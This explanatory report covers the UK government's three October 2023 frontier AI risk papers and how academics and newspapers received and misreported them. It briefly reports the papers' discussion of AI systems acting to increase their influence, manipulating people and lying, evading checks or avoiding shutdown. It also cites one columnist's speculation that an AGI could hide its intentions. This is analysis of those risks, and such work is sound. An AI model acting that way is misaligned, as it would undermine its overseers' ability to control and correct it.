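# How the UK's 2023 frontier AI risk papers were received and criticised

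## What the three papers said

In October 2023 the British government published three papers on the risks of frontier AI, its term for general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the best then available. Ministers announced them on 26 October, six days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The papers were background reading for the delegates, but academics, journalists, campaigners and parliamentarians also read them, and soon disagreed about whether the government had described the right risks and about the evidence for them.

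### Authors, dates and purpose

The UK Government's press release that day, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presented the three papers as parts of a single report. But they have different authors and rely on different kinds of evidence, so a valid criticism of one may not apply to the other two.

The main paper is the discussion paper, *Frontier AI*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the UK ministry in charge of AI policy, wrote it as a resource for the summit. *Frontier AI* describes what the models of late 2023 could do, how they might improve and what risks they posed, and concludes that the subject needs more research.

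Eight experts commented on the text: Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner; Sara Hooker of the research lab Cohere For AI; Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton; William Isaac of Google DeepMind; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models; Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute; and John McDermid, who works on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York. Bengio and Christiano were already among seven advisers to the government's AI taskforce, according to a ministerial statement of September 2023 on Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

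The panel that reviewed DSIT's paper "only provided comments for consideration", according to the acknowledgements, and the paper represents neither the panel's views nor a government policy position. Readers therefore can't treat its individual statements as endorsed by panel members such as Bengio or Narayanan, or as commitments by ministers.

The foresight report, the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence. Its staff did the work between April and September 2023 and consulted more than 50 experts, "often with unreasonable deadlines", according to the acknowledgements. Those thanked include Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and scholars of technology and society such as Jack Stilgoe and Shannon Vallor.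 This paper, too, opens with a statement that it is not government policy, and it includes a separate disclaimer on behalf of the experts.

Much of the foresight report consists of five scenarios for the world in 2030. In one, open-source developers release autonomous AI agents that take the public by surprise, and terrorist groups try to use them to develop bioweapons. In another, capable but relatively narrow systems put people out of work. A third describes an "AI 'Wild West'" of fraud and impersonation. In a fourth, the future is on a "knife edge" after a company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most mental tasks, and evaluators cannot be sure that it is safe. In the last, AI disappoints and investors go elsewhere.

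GO-Science later explained how it arrived at these five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an updated set. Its staff picked five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics) and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They discarded the inconsistent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13. GO-Science left new government interventions out of the scenarios so that officials could test policies against them, and it deliberately avoided any scenario that was largely benign. It stressed that the scenarios were not predictions, and reading them as forecasts gives a gloomier picture than the method can support. A longer version, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), was added to the other papers online as Annex C on 28 April 2025.

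The security assessment, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is only six pages long and names no author or department. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, attributed it to the "UK intelligence communities", but the document lists intelligence assessments as just one of its sources, alongside research, expert insights and open sources. The assessment looked about 18 months ahead and left out military uses. Its main finding was that generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images and other content, was more likely by 2025 to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. It ranked digital risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images as the most likely and the most damaging over that period.

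Of the three papers, this one has the most exact language about probability. A scale at the end gives each phrase a range, such as 25 to 35 per cent for "unlikely", 80 to 90 for "highly likely" and 95 to 100 for "almost certain". When the authors judged it unlikely that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025, they still meant at least a one in four chance, which is probably more than most readers would take from the word.

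### The definition and the three headings

All three papers define frontier AI, in the UK Government's words, as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many different kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 these were mainly large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a vast body of text. DSIT gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. A model at the frontier in 2023 no longer counts once better ones arrive, and later frontier systems need not be language models. The definition mostly excludes narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small set of tasks.

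GO-Science did not use the definition consistently. It applied the term to existing models, but in a passage on future capabilities it wrote that systems would need better memory, planning and autonomy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". The best models of 2023 already met the definition as written.

DSIT first described several conditions that could make many individual risks worse. Developers cannot explain how their models produce answers or test them in every situation where people will use them. The industry had no established safety standards. Companies racing their competitors also have too little reason to pay for safety, because society bears much of the harm from an unsafe model. The UK Government compared this problem to carbon emissions.

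DSIT then sorted the risks under three headings. One of them, societal harms, covers damage to the information people rely on, disruption to jobs, and bias. For example, DSIT said that models can reproduce and magnify the prejudices in their training text, and that removing race and gender from the data has generally failed to fix this, because a model can infer both from names, locations and other details.

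Misuse covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. DSIT made the general claim that frontier AI would "almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated attackers.

DSIT described two ways people could lose control of AI. They may hand over one decision after another because AI systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. Or an AI system may itself act to increase its influence. For this second route, the system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals its developers never intended. DSIT saw early signs of relevant abilities in the models of 2023, such as manipulating people and keeping up a lie in a simple game, but judged them insufficient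 to pose significant risks.

### How the authors hedged

Loss of control is the most alarming subject in the discussion paper and the most heavily qualified. DSIT called the catastrophic form "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It wrote that many experts thought the likelihood very low and some thought the subject a distraction from present harms, while many others considered a permanent and catastrophic loss of control a real possibility. It also conceded that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years. DSIT gave no estimate of its own for the probability of losing control.

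DSIT also acknowledged a gap in the evidence on weapons. The gap concerned uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. DSIT wrote that it "remains unclear" whether frontier AI gave any help beyond a web search, because studies had not yet controlled for web search.

The foresight report is similarly hedged, and at points more sharply. GO-Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could threaten human existence, which is a weak claim, and added that many experts saw few plausible routes to such an outcome. The report also warned that many of those who predicted the imminent arrival of AGI had a commercial interest in it. It said that focusing on unpredictable future risks "at the expense of clear near-term risks" would be inefficient, a point that critics of the government's approach could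 have agreed with.

The UK Government also qualified its selection of risks. "There are many risks we omit," it wrote in the introduction to the discussion paper, and under two of the three headings it repeated that choosing a few examples was not meant to downplay the rest. DSIT named as the "overarching risk" a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits, rather than extinction. Most importantly, DSIT acknowledged that some experts considered some of the risks overstated but stated that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks", so it did not set out to weigh the arguments on both sides.

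DSIT concluded that the risks deserve further research "regardless of likelihood". Showing that some catastrophe is very improbable therefore does not refute the conclusion. But if likelihood does not decide which risks deserve study, a critic may fairly ask how DSIT chose the ones it included.

### Evidence, framing and policy

An evidence criticism is an objection that a claim in the papers is false, unsupported or impossible to check. Suppose a chemist says chatbots give an amateur no more help in making a nerve agent than a good library does. Researchers could ask two groups to plan a harmless but comparable synthesis, one with a chatbot and one without, and compare how far each got. The result would be evidence for or against the chemist's claim, though it might not settle the argument.

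A framing criticism is an objection to what the papers selected, emphasised, named or left out. It can be valid even if every claim in the papers is true. For example, a campaigner could accept every sentence in the discussion paper but still object that officials wrote at length about AI escaping human control and did not mention landlords who use algorithms to screen tenants.

A policy criticism is about what the government did or failed to do, regardless of what the papers contained. One example is a trade unionist's view that ministers should have drafted a law instead of hosting a conference.

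A better study would answer the chemist's objection, but not the campaigner's or the trade unionist's. More data on tenant screening could show how common the harm is, but would not settle the campaigner's objection about how much space the paper should have given it. The trade unionist's objection, unlike the campaigner's, would stand even if the papers had never been published.

Some objections are harder to classify as criticisms of evidence or of framing. Readers of the security assessment cannot see the intelligence behind it, and a complaint about that is an evidence criticism, since an open study of the same question would meet it. So is the complaint, which the UK Government itself reported from some experts, that nobody can test claims about systems that do not exist yet. The necessary study cannot be done yet, but the objection is still that evidence is missing. The charge that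 the papers "exaggerate" extinction is more ambiguous. It may mean that the authors overestimated the probability of extinction, which is a point about evidence, or that they gave it too much space, which is a point about framing. As DSIT offered no probability, the second reading will often be the better one.

The timing makes the sorting harder still, because the papers, the Prime Minister's speech and the summit all fell within eight days. The papers and speech came out on 26 October, and the summit closed on 2 November. In the speech, Sunak presented the papers, announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and declined to rush into regulation. A day later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), which announced the government's own suggested safety processes for AI companies. Scully (2023),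 a junior technology minister, also began with the speech when he reported on the summit to Parliament on 9 November.

People who commented that week often had several of these things to respond to at once. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of scientists' comments for journalists, puts the speech and the discussion paper under one headline, which credits the paper to GO-Science instead of DSIT. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), academics replied to the speech a week before the summit. One of them, the engineer Lionel Tarassenko, had also contributed to the foresight report.

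At the top of *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, Computer Weekly reported that experts still saw "too big a focus on catastrophic but speculative risks" over harms already happening. That criticism could apply to the papers, the speech or the summit, but it doesn't fit them equally well. According to the UK Government's press release, the summit was to focus on misuse and loss of control, with election disruption, bias, crime and online safety as additional topics. The discussion paper covered societal harms first, under their own heading.

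## What academics and engineers said in the first days

The Science Media Centre, a London charity that supplies journalists with scientists' views, published the main collection of expert comment from that week, a roundup of responses to Sunak's speech and the discussion paper. Fewer than half of its 22 contributors mentioned any of the three papers, and most of the others wrote about regulation, the summit or the new AI Safety Institute.

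### How the Centre gathers comments

The Science Media Centre keeps a database of experts it can call when their subject is in the news. In a guide for people thinking of joining, it says it has more than 3,000. It warns that new members may have to respond quickly, because most stories are big for only a day, but says they can decline.

According to its *FAQs from journalists* (2016), the Science Media Centre recruits scientists, engineers and other experts who work at respected institutions, publish in peer-reviewed journals and are willing to talk to the media. It does not choose them by their opinions, seek balance from outside science, or go looking for a scientist who holds the opposite view.

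This is a sensible way to get journalists informed quotations the same day, but it can't show how opinion divides among AI researchers. The Centre did not publish how many people it approached about the speech, so the 22 replies could have come from 25 requests or 200. People with strong views or an active press office were probably more likely to answer. The method also leaves out campaigners and trade unionists who aren't scientists.

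Seventeen of the 22 commenters were from British universities, including four from Oxford. The other five were from the engineering firm Arup, three professional bodies for engineers and computing specialists, and the startup Aligned AI. None of the 22 represented a company that trains frontier models.

The academics and engineers who commented had very little time to respond. In notes published with its *expert reaction to high numbers of flu hospitalisations*, the Science Media Centre distinguishes roundups, for which scientists can read new research before it comes out, from rapid reactions to breaking news. The comments on Sunak's speech look more like rapid reactions. Nicole Wheeler, who works on microbiology and computing at the University of Birmingham, referred to "his speech today" and to the report "released today".

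The UK government (2023) dates the web page for the discussion paper 25 October, the day before the speech. Readers therefore had about a day with it at most, unless they received an advance copy, which no contributor mentions. Several probably had only hours. Oxford University had published its page of reactions by the afternoon of the speech; the copy in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023) is timed at 3.56pm. The discussion paper has more than 270 notes, many citing several studies, and nobody could have checked more than a few of them by then.

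Some contributors may not have been responding to a question about the papers. Natasha McCarthy's comment matches, word for word, the Royal Academy of Engineering's press statement in *Academy responds to Prime Minister's speech on AI*. Three of the four Oxford academics in the roundup also appear on their university's page with the same or nearly the same text. If such contributors don't mention the papers, that doesn't show that they approved of them, or that they had read them and found nothing worth saying.

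### Counting the comments

The table below sorts the comments by whether they mention any of the papers, even in passing, and by whether they contain praise, evidence criticism, framing criticism or policy criticism. One comment can count under several of these four categories.

Only criticism of the papers counts as evidence or framing criticism, so a comment that ignores the papers can't contain either. Objections to what Sunak said in his speech count as policy criticism, because the speech was a government action. Praise in the first column means approval of the papers, and in the other two it means approval of the speech, the summit or the government's plans.

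The last column adds the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), a page of reactions from the same day. Four of its seven contributors are already in the roundup, so only three are new. The count leaves out the Science Media Centre's separate page, *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, because it is about the summit itself.

| | Roundup: mentions the papers | Roundup: does not mention them | Oxford's page: new contributors |
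|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Praise | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Evidence criticism | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Framing criticism | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy criticism | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| None of these | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ten of the 25 people mentioned the papers, though a few of the entries are judgement calls. For example, Kerry McInerney, an AI ethics researcher at Cambridge, objected to the phrase "social harms", which appears in Sunak's speech and on the government's web page for the discussion paper. The paper's own heading is "societal harms". She named neither the speech nor the web page, so she is counted among those who did not mention the papers.

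It is also debatable whether the only criticism of the evidence should count as one. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, mentioned the discussion paper only to note that it cited his research, which he believes removes a main reason to fear AI as an existential threat.

Nobody in the roundup called a specific statement in the papers false, but this is weak evidence that the papers were accurate. A reader can spot a missing topic by skimming the headings, but showing that a claim is wrong requires checking the source and knowing the subject. With a few hours to respond, most people could only comment on what the papers covered. For example, Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said the papers left out the environmental impact of AI, and Kieran Zucker of Leeds said they left out narrow AI.

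More surprisingly, none of the ten accused the papers of giving too much space to human extinction. Mike Cook of King's College London made a similar complaint about Sunak's speech, and Tayyar Madabushi made one about the wider debate. Mittelstadt was relieved to find more on near-term risks than he had expected, and Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton thought the speech and report showed the government moving away from existential risk. Wheeler thought the report had not overhyped the risks.

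On 25 October, before Sunak spoke, a panel at the Royal Society criticised the government, some developers and the media for their recent emphasis on existential risk, according to Computer Weekly. The panel had had little time to read the papers, so its criticism can't be taken as a verdict on them.

Contributors who didn't mention the papers mostly discussed what the government should do. Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, rejected Sunak's view that ministers had to understand AI fully before considering regulation, and wanted international negotiations to start at once. Michael Rovatsos of Edinburgh called the AI Safety Institute sensible but expected it to concentrate on narrow national security threats, probably in close collaboration with the dominant companies. In the roundup, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argued that rules often produce innovation, as they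 did with car safety. On Oxford's page, she wrote that researchers, many of them women, had warned about AI for years, and that Sunak had taken an interest only when powerful men with ties to big technology companies did.

Gina Neff of Cambridge, who attended the speech by invitation, objected that the summit's agenda left out what most people care about. Her *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) records that she made the point that day on the BBC's early evening news and on Radio 4. Her comment reached a large audience but did not address the quality of the papers.

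### Judgements of the papers as a whole

Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, gave the most favourable overall assessment. She thought the reports did "a good job of synthesising the literature" on language models, their risks and future scenarios. Her mention of scenarios suggests that she was considering the foresight report as well as the discussion paper; no other contributor clearly considered both. She added that extinction at the hands of superintelligent systems was far less likely than job disruption, a view that the discussion paper does not contradict.

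Liakata wanted a more diverse set of experts to deal with these problems, especially academics who work on language technology or have experience in social science. She did not want to leave decisions to large technology companies.

The foresight report's acknowledgements give this some support. The UK government thanked 50 people by name, and 15 of them held posts at technology companies, including seven at Google DeepMind. Going by job titles and known fields, about five came from economics, public policy, law, ethics or the study of technology and society. Liakata was the only one of the 50 with "natural language processing" in her title. The list doesn't show how much influence each person had.

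Sanjay Modgil, who teaches artificial intelligence at King's College London, raised a similar point in a mild criticism of government policy that did not mention the papers. He called Sunak's measures commendable, but expected AI to change society far more than the industrial revolution did, whereas Sunak had treated the two as equal. He argued that understanding such a change would take more than technical knowledge. The government was then recruiting technologists to advise on safety, and Modgil was waiting to see whether it would give philosophers and social and political scientists a central role.

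Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey called the new report "a good summary of the state of AI", but warned against mixing messages about existential threat with messages about economic opportunity. He may have been criticising the report, the speech or both. The discussion paper does mix the two messages. Its introduction moves from drug discovery and productivity to risks that could "threaten global stability", and presents discussing the risks as a way to capture the benefits. A reader could finish it unsure whether the government was more worried about AI going wrong or about Britain missing out on it. But discussing only one would have been less honest, and Rogoyski asked for clarity on both.

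Much of the rest of his comment supports the papers. He agreed that AI would disrupt jobs, and wanted companies that displace workers to help pay for their retraining. He thought the concern that AI might help terrorists create weapons was legitimate, but saw filtering out the dangerous information as technically difficult and deciding who should do it as an ethical problem. He wrote that "nobody knows how to do that yet" about keeping powerful systems aligned with human interests, and DSIT also described that problem as unsolved.

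Jonathan Aitken, an AI specialist at the University of Sheffield, was struck by the lack of attention to education in both the speech and the report. He argued that people need education to understand AI's benefits and dangers, and that the country needs it to build a skilled workforce. Rogoyski, however, thought the Prime Minister had stressed the importance of education in the same speech. The text is closer to Aitken's account, since Sunak gave education reform a single line, in a list of Britain's strengths.

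Aitken's second objection was that the report had overlooked inequality within the AI industry. He acknowledged that it discussed bias and fairness, but wrote that white men still dominate the field in the UK and that the status quo could persist without a broader workforce. The discussion paper does omit this subject. Its passages on bias do not discuss who builds the systems, and its section on jobs is about workers whom AI may displace. It says little about education beyond a remark that media literacy is crucial but hard to improve.

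Both of Aitken's criticisms are about framing, and DSIT's admission that it had left out many risks only partly answers them. The case for including the workforce is stronger, because the make-up of development teams may help explain the biased systems the paper describes. Education is more a remedy than a risk, and it arguably belonged in the speech.

Stuart Armstrong, co-founder and chief researcher of Aligned AI, was the only contributor to give page numbers, but he overstated the report's claims. He wrote that it made the "bold claim" that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. DSIT had reported a catastrophic loss of control only as a disputed possibility, and did not predict the destruction of humanity.

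Armstrong also wrote that his company had made "substantial progress" on getting AI to follow human intentions, even in situations unlike its training data. He cited a Fortune article about the company's claimed breakthrough on CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers use to test whether an AI system keeps pursuing the intended goal when its surroundings change. Success there might be a useful step, but it would not show that the method works on a large language model. Progress on the problem is also compatible with DSIT's statement that nobody has solved it. Armstrong neither praised nor faulted the paper in this comment, so it appears under none of the table's four headings.

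### Commentators' interests

The Centre asks contributors to declare their interests, and seven of the 22 did so for this roundup. Cohn, Véliz and Rovatsos reported none. Peter Bannister, who spoke for the Institution of Engineering and Technology, runs a life sciences company. Ramchurn heads Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme, and is joint chief executive of a company that works on AI and decarbonisation.

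The other two declarations bear more directly on the papers. Liakata reported that GO-Science had consulted her for the foresight report, so she was partly praising work she had helped with. Her praise deserves less weight than an outsider's, but her complaint about the range of experts perhaps deserves more, because she had seen some of the process and had no obvious reason to criticise it. Armstrong declared his position at Aligned AI, which he describes as a "frontier alignment startup". Such a company can expect more interest in its work if governments take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. His claims could still be true, but they need better independent evidence than the news story he offered.

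The other 15 contributors, including seven of the ten who mentioned the papers, had not replied to the Science Media Centre's request to declare their interests. Under its *register of interests policy*, last reviewed in February 2025, the Centre marks such cases "no declaration received" so that nobody mistakes a missing reply for a declaration of no interests. It trusts the declarations it receives and questions them only if it suspects that something important is missing.

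DSIT also cited work by at least three of the ten people who discussed the papers, though no declaration mentions this. Tayyar Madabushi and Wheeler both pointed it out in their comments. Armstrong did not, although DSIT's notes cite a 2016 paper on AI development races that he wrote with Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

One academic reference among hundreds hardly matters. Wheeler's case is more significant because she praised the government's treatment of biological risks in a paper that drew on a report she had worked on, probably the Nuclear Threat Initiative study that DSIT cited in six notes to its section on biological and chemical weapons. An author will naturally like a paper that agrees with her, but the expertise that led DSIT to her work is also a good reason for journalists to ask her opinion. In a small field like AI and biosecurity, they may struggle to find a knowledgeable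 commentator whom the government hasn't cited.

Oxford's page has no declarations of interest. Lionel Tarassenko used it to question the value of thinking about long-term risks without supporting data, but the page does not mention his part in the foresight report.

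## How newspapers and columnists reported the papers

Most people who heard about the three papers probably did so through news reports of Sunak's speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. Some of these reports were frightening, such as *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'* (Cooke, 2023), from the broadcaster GB News. The word "extinction" does not appear in the main text of the UK Government's discussion paper. Comparing the papers with the press release, the speech and the news reports shows where such language was introduced and who left out the papers' caveats.

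### What Sunak and his press office said

Sunak began by saying that it would have been easier to talk about AI's opportunities, but that he owed the public honesty about the risks. He called publishing the papers a "highly unusual step" and said they provided a "stark warning". He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, help terrorists, and help criminals with cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, people could lose control of it completely.

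He then quoted a statement from earlier that year in which hundreds of AI experts called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He immediately added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this "right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still wanted governments to act, because the consequences would be so serious and many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

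This passage is about a tenth of the speech. It covers misuse and loss of control but leaves out most of the societal harms, which DSIT had put first. The published text does not mention job losses, and it mentions bias only later, as something for the new AI Safety Institute to study.

The UK Government's press release is much calmer. It does not mention extinction, existential threats or catastrophe, and the advance extract from the speech said only that Sunak would address "new dangers and new fears". But the press office carelessly listed loss of control among the risks that frontier models "currently present", whereas DSIT had judged that the 2023 models lacked the abilities to pose a significant risk of that kind.

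### Three claims compared

Journalists emphasised different risks from the papers. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* led with the most extreme possibility. Spyro (2023) focused on weapons in *'Get AI wrong and it could be used to build chemical weapons'*, written for the Daily Express, a right-wing newspaper. *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*, in CIR Magazine, a trade magazine for risk managers, focused on computer security.

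The table follows each of the three claims from the papers to one of these headlines.

| | Loss of control or extinction | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The papers | Discussion paper: "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Foresight report: evidence insufficient to rule out an existential threat, but many experts think it "highly unlikely" | Discussion paper: AI may help people "design" them, but the impact of current systems is "still limited" | Discussion paper: AI is "likely to significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks". Security assessment: AI is "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" |
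| Press release | AI systems "may act autonomously" against our intentions or values | Non-state actors may misuse AI "to design bioweapons" | Non-state actors may misuse AI for "harms like cyber-attacks" |
| Speech | "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity "could lose control of AI completely" | "Get this wrong, and AI could make it easier to build" them | Criminals "could exploit AI for cyber-attacks" |
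| A headline | The Independent: "Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics or nuclear war" | Spyro: "Get AI wrong and it could be used to build chemical weapons" | CIR Magazine: "Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat" |

The Independent's headline on extinction changes the meaning of the statement that Sunak quoted. The experts said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government can reasonably prioritise a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough. The headline's phrase "on same scale" suggests that the three risks are equally large, although the experts encouraged this reading a little by writing of "other societal-scale risks".

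Sunak's reassurance was reported more widely than the headlines suggest. Six reports of the speech all include his remark about not losing sleep. One is the BBC's, which Fiji's public broadcaster, FBC News, republished as *Rishi Sunak says AI has threats and risks* (2023). Two came from the Press Association (PA), the national news agency: the news story in LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023), and an explainer by Landi (2023), *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*. The others are Cooke's report, HuffPost UK's *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak*, and an article by Stickings (2023) for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers*. This small sample may not represent the national press.

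Of the six, only the PA news story, Stickings and Cooke also kept the words "most unlikely", and Cooke placed the full sentence well below her alarming opening. HuffPost UK cut the start of the sentence without marking the cut, so Sunak appears to have said simply that "there is even the risk" of losing control. The BBC wrote "in a worst-case scenario", which conveys how bad the outcome would be but not how likely. It did add that the potential for harm was disputed.

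According to a BBC report carried by FBC News, Sunak also said that losing control could prevent people from switching AI off. The published speech doesn't include this remark, but it isn't an exact record of what he said. For example, the government's text says terrorists could spread "fear and destruction", while the BBC, PA, GB News and HuffPost UK all quote "fear and disruption". He may have made the remark about switching AI off while answering questions. GO-Science's foresight report had also mentioned switching AI off, but as a reason to doubt the existential risk, since an AI system would have to avoid being switched off before it could threaten humanity's existence.

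Press reports differed in how fully they conveyed GO-Science's sentence about an existential threat. Stickings reported all of it, including the view of many experts that the likelihood was very low and the plausible routes few. Landi kept the caveat but weakened it, quoting "unlikely" where GO-Science had written "highly unlikely". The PA news story on LBC reported only that the papers found insufficient evidence to rule out a threat to humanity. It left out the experts' view, which made an admission of ignorance read like a warning.

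City A.M., a London business newspaper, attributed the sentence to Downing Street in the headline of *No10*, although GO-Science had labelled the report "Not a statement of government policy". The article also presented "highly unlikely" as the judgement of GO-Science's experts, when GO-Science had only reported it as the opinion of many experts. The newspaper therefore gave both the threat and the reassurance more official backing than they had.

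The important changes to the claims about weapons came in Sunak's speech. The discussion paper and the press release say "design", whereas Sunak said "build". The UK government's security assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, makes clear that building is harder. It says generative AI could help attackers assemble knowledge, but they would still need components, manufacturing equipment and skills that can be learned only through practice. It judges it almost certain that dependence on physical supply chains will continue to hinder sophisticated physical attacks. It also says that some of these barriers are falling and that AI could speed this up, so Sunak's claim is compatible with the assessment, but he didn't tell his audience that the barriers existed.

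None of the six reports mentions them either, or DSIT's admission that nobody knew whether frontier AI was more useful than a web search for this purpose. Sunak had to keep his speech short, but the reporters could read the papers and had less excuse for the omissions. Two of the six reports, the BBC's and Stickings's, drew on the security assessment in some detail. The BBC listed the assessment's warnings about terrorism and weapons but left out the supply chains, which appear right after the sentence on terrorist capabilities.

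Some outlets also strengthened Sunak's wording. The Express headline changed "make it easier to build" to "could be used to build", although Spyro's opening sentence is accurate. HuffPost UK dropped the condition "Get this wrong". The Independent's subheading had Sunak saying that AI could help terrorists build bioweapons, which combined two consecutive sentences of the speech, one about weapons and one about terrorists. This isn't unreasonable, because the security assessment discusses weapons in the hands of violent non-state groups.

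Sunak's claim about cyberattacks was weaker than those in the papers. He said only that criminals "could exploit" AI for such attacks, while DSIT expected frontier AI to make existing cyber risks significantly worse and the security assessment ranked digital risks highest. He also left out DSIT's qualifications that the models of 2023 gave attackers only limited help, because they often made things up, and that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

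The BBC, LBC, The Independent, the Express, GB News and HuffPost UK all left cyberattacks out of their headlines. CIR Magazine fairly represented the assessment, reporting that AI would probably help create faster and larger attacks by 2025. The BBC listed AI helping to "plan and carry out cyberattacks" but omitted the judgement that fully automated hacking was unlikely by 2025. Overall, the danger that officials were most confident about received the least prominent coverage, perhaps because readers already knew about hacking and fraud.

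### Confusion between the papers

Several reporters mixed up the three papers. *UK report lists potential AI risks and doomsday scenarios* (2023), from the trade website DailyAI, quotes the foresight report on existential threats but attributes the words to the discussion paper. *'New dangers and fears': Sunak outlines AI risks ahead of summit*, from the South African news channel eNCA, attributes the security assessment's findings to a study written with the support of 50 experts, but those experts had contributed to the foresight report. It does quote the assessment's cautious main finding about existing and new risks.

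Stickings wrote that GO-Science had based its statement about existential risk on sources including British intelligence. The government had said that the security assessment drew on such sources, but that paper doesn't discuss existential risk. The error may lead readers to assume that spies have secret evidence about AI and human extinction.

The government is partly to blame, since its press release described all three papers together as "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments". A journalist on a deadline could easily apply the description of one paper to another.

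Stickings also reported warnings of "catastrophic consequences" if AI learned to evade checks or rewrite its own code. This closely matches the foresight report's "knife edge" scenario, in which some researchers in an imagined 2030 fear such an outcome. Stickings presented the fear as a warning from ministers' reports, which makes it look like an official finding, although GO-Science had attributed it to imaginary researchers.

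### Charges of catastrophism

On 3 November, the day after the summit closed, ConservativeHome, a website for supporters of the governing Conservative Party, published an opinion piece accusing the summit of abandoning real-world concerns for "sci-fi narratives about the impending AI apocalypse". Its author wanted governments to deal with unemployment, inequality and the quality of work, and to leave existential risk to philosophers. The piece criticises how ministers used the summit and never mentions the three papers.

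Its argument would have been harder to make against the discussion paper, which has a section on jobs. The author cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could put 300 million jobs at risk, and DSIT had reproduced a chart from a Goldman Sachs study of the same subject. Both also cite a statistic about how many of today's jobs did not exist in 1940.

The ConservativeHome author defined frontier AI as powerful systems with potentially disastrous consequences for humanity, which makes any summit on frontier AI a summit about disaster. The government's definition does not mention danger, and it covers the chatbots that office workers were already using. The author also accepted that AI might help people create biological weapons, citing a study by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and a warning from the head of the AI company Anthropic. Such misuse was one of the summit's two main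 subjects, so the charge of science fiction applies at most to the other, loss of control.

In the Spectator, a conservative weekly, Heale (2023) targeted Sunak's speech. He wrote in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that "Dr Doom" seemed an apt nickname for the Prime Minister at certain points. His opening paragraph, which mentions superintelligence, loss of control and extinction together, is a fair description of the gloomiest part of the speech, but it omits Sunak's statement that such cases were the most unlikely.

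In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill noted that people had already criticised the summit's "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks" and its narrow guest list. But Gill gave Sunak credit for trying to lead internationally.

Critics on the left were more troubled by how little Sunak proposed to do. Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023) reported that unions and experts thought his light-touch approach was failing to protect workers. The socialist newspaper pointed out that he had compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons and pandemics, yet refused to "rush to regulate". Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, made a similar point to the BBC, asking Sunak to back up his words with action. This complaint relies on taking Sunak's warning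 at face value, so someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can't easily make it.

Eugene van der Watt of DailyAI was more alarmed than the government. He doubted that a two-day summit could do much about the risks the papers described, and speculated that an AGI already at large might read the papers and hide its intentions. DSIT and GO-Science had made no such suggestion about the systems of 2023.

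### Where the alarm came from

The first alarming headlines appeared before Sunak had spoken. At 10.34pm on 25 October, LBC published a PA preview, *Sunak to address benefits and possible existential threat in speech on AI* (2023), which reported that a government paper warned of a possible existential threat. The paper, the foresight report, qualified the warning with doubts but included it in the executive summary, where journalists would be sure to find it.

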